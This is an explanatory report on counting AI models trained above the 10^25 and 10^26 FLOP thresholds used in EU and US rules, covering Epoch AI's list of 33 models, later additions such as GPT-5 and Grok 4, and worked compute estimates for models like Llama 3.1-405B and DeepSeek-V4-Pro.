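# How many AI models have been trained with more than 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

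## What the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds are and what is being counted

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Chip speed is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second. Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have used two training compute thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, to single out the most powerful models for extra obligations. Researchers have since adopted the same thresholds to count very large models.

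Lawmakers chose compute largely because it is convenient. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), compute combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in one number, which a developer can estimate fairly easily. Developers also allocate computing resources before training starts, so they can usually tell in advance whether a model will pass a threshold. The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but it is still informative. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps the main public datasets on the subject, cites the link between training compute and benchmark scores as a reason why regulators use compute in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

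In one worked example, the Commission assumes that an H100, a chip widely used for AI training, runs at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one chip would take about 640 years to perform 10^25 operations, and 10,000 chips would take a little over three weeks. The same 10,000 chips would take almost eight months to perform 10^26. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or about twice the lower threshold and a fifth of the higher one. The largest publicly known training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 24 times as much as GPT-4.

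### The thresholds in law

The lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, comes from the European Union's AI Act. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this counts as having "high impact capabilities", which makes it a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The threshold is still in force. The Commission's *Article 51* page shows it unchanged in the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, after a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus.

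Crossing 10^25 creates a presumption of systemic risk. The provider can try to rebut it, but bears the burden of proving that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model that never reached 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The number of models above 10^25 can therefore differ from the number with systemic risk, even with perfect information about compute. The legislators also expected the figure to change. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page calls it an "initial threshold", and the Commission can amend it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require reopening the Act itself.

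The 10^26 threshold comes from *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden issued in October 2023. It required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, according to *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* by the law firm Linklaters.

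Days before that change of administration, the Commerce Department had put the same number into an export-control rule, the AI Diffusion Framework. The rule required licences to export advanced chips and the weights (the numerical parameters) of the most advanced models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives 10^26 FLOP as the rule's threshold for "controlled models". Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule, which nevertheless stayed in the federal code. In May 2026, Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, although the agency was treating it as no longer in force. Commerce rescinded it in a rule effective on 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing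 Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also confirms that the Framework was never enforced. The rescission also removed the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 of 2026 instead uses a classified benchmarking process to decide which systems are "covered frontier models" based on their cyber capabilities.

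California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act still define a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to EY, a bill called the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026" would override state laws aimed specifically at AI model development but leave states their authority over deployed uses. If Congress passed it in that form, the 10^26 threshold could disappear from state law too.

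### What goes into the total

Training has several stages, and whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on which of them go into the sum. EU law uses a cumulative figure. It covers pre-training, the long first run on a very large body of data, and also later fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data (training examples that a model has generated). As a general rule the European Commission wants providers to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and they are quite specific:

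- If a developer generates 100 synthetic examples and keeps the best 10 for training, the compute behind all 100 counts, provided that the data are not publicly accessible.
- If a developer builds a model by merging the weights of existing ones, the compute that went into those weights counts.
- Evaluations, safety testing and exploratory research do not count, and neither do failed experiments whose results the developer discards.
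- In distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one, the compute that trained the larger model does not count.

Under the distillation rule, a small model can get most of its ability from a parent model trained with 10^26 FLOP and still be counted at well under 10^25 FLOP.

These details matter mostly for models near a threshold. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses another 3 × 10^24 for fine-tuning and private synthetic data. The cumulative total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the model falls under the EU presumption. An outsider who knows only about the pre-training run would not count it as above the threshold.

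### What counts as one model

Even if we knew every model's training compute, the count would still depend on what is treated as one model. Much of the apparent disagreement between published figures comes from differences in that choice.

The largest differences between counts come from later versions of the same model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released DeepSeek-V3 and then trained it further to make DeepSeek-R1, a model specialised in step-by-step reasoning. Epoch AI counts only distinct new training runs in its projections, so by its method V3 and R1 are one model, although a count of releases would include both. (The pair is only an example, since outside estimates put V3 at a few times 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds.) Epoch AI doesn't count post-trained variants separately because they are numerous and hard to track. It acknowledges that some of them are significant in their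 own right, and that a regulator who treats each deployed variant as a separate model would get a higher number.

EU practice is close to Epoch AI's when the original developer does the further development. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run, and it counts any later changes by the provider, before or after release, as part of the same model. R1 would therefore be a later stage of V3.

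Under the European Commission's indicative criterion, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model, with its own obligations, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to be one too, and so adds one to the legal count.

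Outside companies often do not know how much compute was used to train the original model. If they cannot estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (a third of 10^25) for a model with systemic risk. For an original trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the cutoff is therefore about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP if the modifier knows or can estimate that figure, and fifty times lower if it cannot. The Commission said in 2025 that few modifications met the criterion and that it was writing mainly for future cases.

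Other choices are simpler but shift the totals just as surely:

- *Cumulative or yearly.* A cumulative count includes every crossing up to a date, and it cannot fall even if nobody trains another large model. A yearly count includes only new crossings. Kumar and Manning's figure of approximately 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 is cumulative.
- *Models or developers.* One company may own several of the models on a list. A regulator needs both numbers, because some EU duties, such as technical documentation, apply to each model, while a provider can write a single copyright policy for all of them.
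- *Released or merely trained.* Public datasets depend on announcements. EU law can reach further, since a provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends, and a model used only inside a company can count as placed on the market if it is essential to a service for others.
- *All models or notable ones.* Both of the main projections draw on Epoch AI's dataset of notable models. To enter it, a model must meet at least one of five criteria, which Kumar and Manning list: over 1,000 citations, a training cost above $1 million, over a million monthly users, state-of-the-art performance, or clear historical significance.

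The notability filter removes many models far from the frontier and probably few close to it. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP and considered only 156 of them notable. A model above 10^25 FLOP is much more likely to qualify, if only because it is so expensive to train. But the frontier keeps rising, and the largest known run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, used 50 times the lower threshold. Some models just above 10^25 FLOP may therefore attract little notice now.

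The EU presumption covers only general-purpose models. When Kumar and Manning wrote in April 2025, it was unclear whether these included image and video generators. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 largely settled this by including models that turn text into images or video, as long as they can do a wide range of tasks. A system that only plays chess or models the weather is excluded, however much compute was used to train it.

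### Known count and true count

Nobody outside the companies can directly observe the true count, which is the number of models that have crossed a threshold. The known count is the number of these models that outsiders have identified.

A model can be missing from the known count because its developer never revealed it. Epoch AI thinks the largest models of any period are likely to be public, which is plausible for companies that sell access to their best systems, but this is a judgement and hard to check. More often, a model is publicly known but its developer has published no compute figure. For 2023, Epoch AI had 70 notable base models and a training compute value for 44 of them. Most of the other 26 may well have been small, but without a figure or an estimate they cannot appear in a count of models above any threshold.

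Counts also fall short because datasets lag behind model releases. Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of the data for their forecast because the database was a few months behind, which would have made the most recent year appear to have fewer models than it did.

These gaps all make the known count lower than the true one, but estimation errors can shift it in either direction. If an outsider estimates that a model used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP when the real figure is 9 × 10^24, the count wrongly includes a model below the 10^25 threshold. Known counts are probably too low on balance, but they are not strict minimums.

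Kumar and Manning warn that their counts do not translate directly into the number of models a law covers. A model offered only in China is outside EU and US rules, while companies that modify someone else's model may add to the total. The European Commission interprets the EU AI Act as applying to models already on the market in August 2025, though Kumar and Manning thought it might not. Providers of those models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the Commission's interpretation, age alone does not exclude older models such as GPT-4 from the legal count.

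The known count is the only one of these numbers that the public can check, and it is becoming outdated. The best public list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries, none released after mid-2025.

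## The public list of models above 10^25 FLOP and its growth since 2023

Epoch AI compiled the list of 33 models by searching for ones that might have crossed 10^25 FLOP and then estimating the training compute of each. The count therefore leaves out any model above the threshold that the search missed.

### How the search worked

The candidates came from recent releases by leading AI companies, the top of benchmark rankings, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models.

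Epoch AI searched most thoroughly among companies with enough hardware for very large training runs. It named seven (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance) and went through all their recent releases, but checked the other developers in its database of notable models only briefly. Of the seven, only Microsoft has no model on the list. Anthropic, which is not one of the seven, has five, so the other checks evidently caught large models too.

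Epoch AI used benchmarks to help find lesser-known developers. It started with three models that it already placed at or above 10^25 FLOP: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 from the American start-up Inflection AI, and Gemini Ultra, the largest model in Google's first Gemini series. Any model that matched the lowest score among the three became a candidate. The benchmarks included MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Epoch AI also searched two general rankings, Chatbot Arena and HELM.

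Epoch AI used a lower threshold for deciding which Chinese models to examine. It looked at every model on two China-focused leaderboards, CompassRank and CompassArena, that scored above models known to have used just under 10^25 FLOP, such as Yi Lightning and Llama 3-70B.

Benchmark cutoffs like these include many models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, and more of them every year, because developers keep getting better results from the same compute. DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, scores 133 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of benchmark performance, while the original GPT-4 scores 126 with over six times the compute. Including too many models is the safer error, since the researchers can discard a candidate once they have estimated its compute. But a search by benchmark can miss a large model that performs badly, or one whose developer publishes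 no scores.

Epoch AI then added the candidates to the wider database and estimated their compute. Where a developer had published enough about the model and its data, or about the chips and the length of the run, Epoch AI could calculate the estimate with simple arithmetic. For most other language models, it inferred the compute from benchmark scores.

Image and video generators needed a separate search because they have no standard benchmarks. Epoch AI compared the output quality of each leading service with that of a model whose training compute it knew. The reference for video was Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly under 10^25 FLOP. Epoch listed OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 because they did better than Movie Gen, including in tests of user preference, and both companies had the hardware for a larger run. The reference for images was Stable Diffusion 3, which used less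 than 10^23 FLOP, and no image model made the list. Recraft V3 was near the top of the image rankings in mid-2025 although its developer probably lacked the resources for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which suggests that a good image generator doesn't need that much compute. Epoch also searched audio, biology and game-playing models and found none at this scale.

In an earlier Epoch AI project, *Tracking large-scale AI models* (2024), Rahman, Owen and You looked for every model above 10^23 FLOP. They examined all models with at least a billion parameters on Papers With Code, a catalogue of machine learning research, and ran web searches in 15 languages other than English. The Chinese searches found many models they had not known about, while searches of the academic literature added none. They still expected to miss some models, partly because it is often unclear whether a company's chatbot runs on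 its own model or on one from OpenAI. That problem is probably smaller at 10^25 FLOP, because few companies can afford a training run of that size. But models that large can still come from unexpected companies. One of the 33, Metabrain, belongs to the oil company Aramco.

### The 33 models

The search found 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers. The list can include unreleased models, such as Llama 4 Behemoth, whose entry describes it as still in training.

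The list has no dates, so the table below uses the year the developer first announced each model. Epoch AI's confidence labels are high-precision (H), low-precision (L) and speculative (S).

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to mid-year) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (L), GPT-4 Turbo (L) | GPT-4o (L), o1 (S), o3 (S), Sora (S) | GPT-4.5 (L), GPT-4.1 (S) | 8 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (L) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (L), Gemini 2.0 Pro (S), Veo 2 (S) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (S), Veo 3 (S) | 6 |
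| Anthropic | – | Claude 3 Opus (L), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (L) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (L), Claude Opus 4 (S), Claude Sonnet 4 (S) | 5 |
| Inflection AI | Inflection-2 (H) | Inflection-2.5 (L) | – | 2 |
| Meta | – | Llama 3.1-405B (H) | Llama 4 Behemoth (H) | 2 |
| Mistral AI | – | Mistral Large (L), Mistral Large 2 (L) | – | 2 |
| xAI | – | Grok-2 (H) | Grok-3 (H) | 2 |
| Zhipu AI | – | GLM-4 (H), GLM-4-Plus (L) | – | 2 |
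| Aramco | – | Metabrain (L) | – | 1 |
| ByteDance | – | Doubao-pro (H) | – | 1 |
| Huawei | – | – | Pangu Ultra (H) | 1 |
| NVIDIA | – | Nemotron-4 340B (H) | – | 1 |
| All | 4 | 19 | 10 | 33 |

Nine entries are high-precision, 14 are low-precision and 10 are speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no compute figure, only a judgement that the model is probably above the threshold.

The public evidence is weakest for the companies with the most models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models, including all 10 with speculative compute estimates, and none of their models has a high-precision estimate. The evidence is also weaker for newer models. None of the four models from 2023 has a speculative estimate, compared with five of the 19 from 2024 and five of the 10 from the first half of 2025.

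The list does not define its precision labels in numbers, but the wider database defines a similar set of labels that way. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a "Confident" record should be accurate within a factor of 3, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one within a factor of 30, in either direction. The two sets seem to correspond. For example, Llama 3.1-405B is high-precision on the list and Confident in the database, while GPT-4 is low-precision and Likely.

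If they do correspond, very few of the 33 crossings are certain. A high-precision estimate could be three times too high, so it would need to be at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP to guarantee a crossing. Only the estimates for Llama 3.1-405B, Llama 4 Behemoth, Grok-2 and Grok-3 are that large, and Grok-2's is right at the limit. A low-precision estimate would need to be at least 10^26 FLOP, and the largest of these, for GPT-4.5, is 6.4 × 10^25. This test is strict, because most errors should be smaller than the maximum and some estimates will be too low. Still, six entries have estimates of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP or less, so even a modest error could put them below the threshold.

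The list may also be missing models. Epoch AI found 22 more that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP but cannot confidently rule out. For some, the estimate's margin of error includes the threshold. For others, there was too little information for an estimate, but the model's ranking and its developer's resources suggest it could have crossed. The video generators Kling and Seedance are both in this group. If all 22 had crossed the threshold, the count in mid-2025 would have been 55, but that is very unlikely because each is probably below it.

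Companies based in the United States made 26 of the 33 models. Four came from China, two from France (both by Mistral) and one from Saudi Arabia. The US share is smaller at lower levels of compute. Of the 81 models above 10^23 FLOP that Rahman and colleagues had confirmed by March 2024, 43 came from the United States and 19 from China.

### Growth since 2023

GPT-4 was the first known model above 10^25 FLOP. There were four by the end of 2023, 24 by the end of 2024, about 30 in April 2025 and 33 in mid-2025. Epoch AI described the pace in 2024 as about two new models a month, which roughly fits the increase of 20 that year. The pace briefly rose in early 2025, with six new models in the two months before mid-April, according to an Epoch AI update that Kumar and Manning cite.

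These totals were taken on different dates, and Epoch AI revised its data in between. The current list has 23 models announced by the end of 2024, while the earlier count had 24. Two of the 23, o3 and Gemini 2.0 Pro, became available only in 2025, so a count of released models would be even lower.

The thresholds below 10^25 FLOP filled up earlier. Kumar and Manning give these cumulative year-end counts for notable models with a known or estimated training compute:

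| Threshold | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^23 FLOP | 2 | 9 | 29 | 54 |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | 0 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Each threshold has followed a similar pattern, with a few models passing it in the first year and then more each year. The delay between thresholds is consistent with the growth in training compute, which according to Epoch AI has increased by a factor of 4.4 per year since 2010. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half. Language models passed 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and GPT-4 passed 10^25 FLOP about three years later.

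Models seem to have passed 10^25 FLOP at a faster rate than they passed the previous two thresholds. At the end of the second year, 24 models were above 10^25 FLOP, compared with nine for 10^23 FLOP (counting from 2020) and eight for 10^24 FLOP. Part of the difference comes from the method, since the 24 came from a special search that accepted models without a compute figure. But even without its speculative entries, the current list has 18 models announced before 2025, about twice the count for either earlier threshold.

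Downloadable models followed the closed ones fairly quickly. Rahman and colleagues noted that the largest downloadable model in March 2024 was Falcon-180B, trained with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth as much as GPT-4. Four months later, Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, trained with ten times as much compute as Falcon-180B.

Datasets differ in their counts for lower thresholds. For 10^23 FLOP, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) has five models by 2020 and 32 by 2022, while Kumar and Manning have two and 29. One reason is that Kumar and Manning removed the AlphaGo family as outliers. The first two models above 10^23 FLOP were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. The gap is much wider for 2023, when Rahman and colleagues found 42 new models above 10^23 FLOP, compared with 25 in Kumar and Manning's data, probably because many models of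 that size were not notable enough for the smaller dataset.

Researchers also now treat models of unknown compute differently. Rahman and colleagues listed 81 models confirmed to exceed 10^23 FLOP and put another 86 that might have exceeded it in a separate table. By October 2024, Epoch AI had 127 confirmed models and 94 unconfirmed ones. The list of models above 10^25 FLOP doesn't separate the two groups, and it includes a model with no compute figure if the model seems likely to have exceeded the threshold. Under the older practice, the eight entries without a figure would move to a separate table and the count would be 25.

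### Counting base models only

Epoch AI's list, like its projections, is meant to leave out later versions of a model already counted. For instance, the many variants of Llama 3.1-405B share a single entry. But Epoch AI does not apply this rule strictly. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 have separate entries, although according to those entries they were probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. That model may well have been GPT-4o itself.

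If o1 and o3 both share a base with GPT-4o, the 33 entries represent 31 base models. According to its entry, Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably built on a model at least as capable as Gemini 1.5 Pro. If that was another Gemini model on the list, the number falls to 30. But a reasoning model could have a base that its developer never released separately, and it would then still count as a separate entry in a list of base models. A reasonable range is therefore 30 to 33.

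The number could be lower if other entries are also continuations of earlier models. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GLM-4-Plus and Inflection-2.5 all had predecessors on the list, and it is unclear from their entries whether the developers trained them from scratch. If none of the four was a new run, the lowest possible figure would be 26. However, Epoch AI gives each of them its own compute estimate, as it would for a new run, so the case for merging them is weaker than for o1 and o3.

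### What the list lacks

The list still had 33 entries in November 2026, almost a year and a half after the newest of those models came out. Epoch AI's wider database kept growing, from over 3,000 models in September 2025 to over 3,700, and Epoch AI aims to add major models within two weeks of their release. However, most of the leading new models in the database have no compute estimate.

Epoch AI's August 2026 table of models with benchmark results shows how this has happened. It contains three models above 10^25 FLOP that are missing from the list:

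- Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025), at 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP
- GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025), at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP
- Qwen3-Max (Alibaba, September 2025), at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

Adding GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max raises the count to at least 36 and makes Alibaba the thirteenth developer. The database labels all three estimates speculative, meaning they could be wrong by a factor of 30. If all three were too high by that much, only Grok 4 would remain above 10^25 FLOP. Under a strict base-model rule, the updated range is 31 to 36, because GPT-5 and Grok 4 might share a base with their developers' earlier models. Qwen3-Max must have had its own training run, because it is much larger than the other Qwen3 models in the table.

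The compute field is blank for nearly all leading closed models released after these three. These include OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 (November 2025) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), Anthropic's from Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. A blank field means that Epoch AI gives no estimate for a model, not that the model is below the threshold.

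The August 2026 table also leaves the compute field blank for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which all have estimates on the list of 33. Those estimates relied mainly on benchmark scores or comparisons with other models. Epoch AI may have lost confidence in such methods, but the table does not include a reason. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is now about six times as high as on the list.

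Several open-weight models released since late 2025 do have estimates, because their developers publish more details, but these estimates are below 10^25 FLOP. The closest is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 3% below the threshold, far less than the margin of error, so it is among the models that nobody can confidently say fall below 10^25 FLOP.

The count of 36 is a minimum because it excludes every model without a compute figure, and some of those very probably used more than 10^25 FLOP. In Epoch AI's table, more than 20 models without a compute figure score higher than GPT-5 on the Capabilities Index. Their scores alone do not prove that they crossed the threshold, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores almost exactly the same as GPT-5 with apparently about a seventh of the compute. Several of them may also share a base model, so adding 20 to the count would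 be wrong. But the companies behind most of them had already crossed the threshold by mid-2025 and have kept releasing new models. If Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each trained just one new base model above 10^25 FLOP since GPT-5, the true count is at least four higher than the known one. The table also covers mainly models that handle language, so successors to video generators such as Sora and Veo would add to the true count.

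## Models placed by published training details

The strongest evidence that a model has crossed 10^25 FLOP is its developer's account of the training run. There are two ways to calculate training compute from such an account, and the European Commission accepts both from companies that must check whether their models exceed the EU threshold.

### Calculating compute from parameters and tokens

For a large language model, the usual rule is:

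C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. According to *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of studying how models improve with scale, the forward pass, when the model makes a prediction, takes about 2 of these. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about 4.

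In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts. The others do no arithmetic for that token, so N should include only the active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026) applies the rule this way. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token. Using the total would make the compute estimate 33 times too high and place the model above 10^26 FLOP.

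Llama 3.1-405B is a simpler case because it is a dense model, meaning that every parameter is active for every token. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is the same. The run would have passed 10^25 FLOP after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through, so the model would fall below the threshold only if Meta had overstated the compute by a factor of almost four. Anyone can count the parameters in the published weights, but the number of tokens comes from Meta alone. The figure covers only pre-training, and any later training adds to it.

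NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a dense model with 341 billion parameters trained on 9 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. NVIDIA used 8 trillion of those tokens in the main phase and the other trillion in a second phase with a different mix of data. The main phase alone comes to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is enough to cross the 10^25 threshold.

### Calculating compute from chips and time

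The second method multiplies four numbers:

C = number of chips × running time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average. It is always well below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from each other.

NVIDIA published enough about Nemotron-4 to try this method too. For most of the run, 6,144 H100 chips processed about 9.4 million tokens every 8 seconds at 41% utilisation. At that pace, 7.6 trillion tokens take about 75 days. Including two shorter stages on fewer chips, the first 8 trillion tokens took about 86 days and 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about 3% more FLOP than the first method gives for the same tokens. Most of the gap probably comes from attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. The first method's simple rule leaves out the part of this work that grows with the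 length of the text. A fuller formula in *ScAn-Bench* includes that part, which adds about 4% for Nemotron-4.

The two results are not fully independent, because developers calculate utilisation from an estimate of the operations the model needs. A better check ignores NVIDIA's utilisation figure. At full speed, the chips could have performed about 4.1 × 10^25 operations in those 86 days, so the model would have missed the threshold only if they ran at less than a quarter of that speed.

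GPT-4 is harder to place because OpenAI did not publish its training hardware or duration when it released the model. Epoch AI bases its estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP on these details, and the table shows one set of inputs that produces the same total.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 25,000 A100s | Assumed |
| Running time | 90 days | Assumed |
| Peak speed per chip | 312 trillion FLOP per second | Manufacturer's specification |
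| Utilisation | 35% | Assumed |

Only the peak speed has a published basis, and using it requires guessing the chip type correctly. The estimate would still exceed 10^25 FLOP if the inputs were off by a fairly large amount. If the true chip count, running time and utilisation were each 20% lower than in the table, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If only the utilisation were wrong, it would have to be below 17% to bring GPT-4 under the threshold. GPT-4 therefore very probably crossed 10^25 FLOP, but the evidence is weaker than for Llama 3.1-405B.

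Analysts differ in the utilisation they assume. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) assumes 55% for hypothetical training runs in Brazil and Mexico, well above the 41% to 42% that NVIDIA achieved with Nemotron-4. Assuming 55% in the GPT-4 example would raise the total to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Peak speed can cause an even larger error because it depends on the number format. Malagon and colleagues use 2,000 trillion FLOP per second for an H100 working with 8-bit numbers, while NVIDIA gives 989 trillion for 16-bit numbers. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format. An outsider who knows the chips and the running time but guesses the wrong format could misestimate the training compute by a factor of two.

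Incomplete hardware details can be enough to show that a model stayed below 10^25 FLOP. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters built a model by further training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. Training used at most 368 B200 chips, and the final run took three weeks. To reach 10^25 FLOP in that time, each chip would have needed to run at about 15 times the peak speed of an H100, far faster than a B200 can run at 16-bit precision. EU rules would also count the compute used to train the original Qwen model. But that model has only 17 billion active parameters, so Alibaba would have needed about 98 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, three times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

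### Models close to the threshold

The European Commission asks providers for estimates that are accurate to within 30%. To stay above 10^25 FLOP after a 30% reduction, an estimate must be at least 1.43 × 10^25. Six of the nine high-precision entries on the public list pass this test: Llama 3.1-405B, Llama 4 Behemoth, Nemotron-4, Doubao-pro, Grok-2 and Grok-3. The other three, Inflection-2, Pangu Ultra and GLM-4, are too close to 10^25 to pass.

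Inflection AI reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2 in its announcement. If the company rounded to two digits, the real figure could be from 9.95 × 10^24 to 1.05 × 10^25. Epoch AI's list includes models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, while the EU presumption applies only above that threshold, so a model at exactly 10^25 would be on the list but outside the presumption.

The case for its successor, Inflection-2.5, is weaker. Inflection AI said the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI nevertheless lists it at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming that it used at least as much compute as Inflection-2 because it performs better. This assumption is questionable, since developers often get better results without more compute. At 40%, Inflection-2.5 would reach 10^25 FLOP only if GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

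Epoch AI calculated that Huawei's Pangu Ultra was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on its parameter count and dataset size. If this estimate is about 10% too high, the model is below the 10^25 threshold. Any later training that the calculation leaves out would raise the total.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is just on the other side. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), confirms the inputs: 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens of pre-training. For each token, the model uses 6 of the 384 specialised experts in each layer, plus one that is always active. The rule gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the threshold. Several small changes would close the gap:

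| Calculation for DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Published figures | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Both published figures at the top of their rounding range | 9.95 × 10^24 |
| 35 trillion tokens instead of 33 trillion | 1.03 × 10^25 |
| 4% added for attention, as in Nemotron-4 | 1.01 × 10^25 |
| 20% added for later training | 1.2 × 10^25 |

V4-Pro would have crossed the threshold at just over 34 trillion tokens, about 3% more than DeepSeek used. Rounding alone cannot account for the difference, but the compute used by attention might. The 4% figure for attention is only a rough guide, because V4-Pro uses a compressed form of attention that needs less compute, but DeepSeek also trained it on much longer texts than NVIDIA used, which increases the compute needed.

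Later training matters more, since the 33 trillion tokens cover only pre-training. After pre-training, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding. These learned first from examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from the scores they receive. DeepSeek then trained a single model to reproduce all the specialists' abilities.

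*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives a way to estimate the compute for reinforcement learning. The model needs one forward pass to generate each answer, a reference model needs another to process the same answer, and the training step takes the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The total is about 10 FLOP per active parameter for each generated token. V4-Pro is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP short of the threshold, so about 600 billion generated tokens, less than 2% of the number in pre-training, would make up the difference.

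DeepSeek's earlier models suggest that later training can easily be this large. Epoch AI estimates that the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 used 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth more than its estimate for DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built from. The difference between the two estimates is uncertain, but V4-Pro would need an increase of only 3%. Epoch AI's figure for V4-Pro matches the pre-training calculation, so it seems to exclude later training.

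Some of the later training probably would not count under EU law, because the specialist models arguably fall under the European Commission's exclusion for parent models in distillation. The final stage would still count, because it changes the parameters of the released model. V4-Pro is more likely than not above 10^25 FLOP on the EU's cumulative measure, even though pre-training alone appears to fall just short.

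### Which models publish enough detail

Most developers who publish both parameter and token counts also release their models' weights. Many of these models were trained with well under 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 4.4 × 10^24 for Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7. One reason is the spread of mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has four times as many parameters as Llama 3.1-405B and was trained on twice as many tokens, but its pre-training took only a quarter of the compute.

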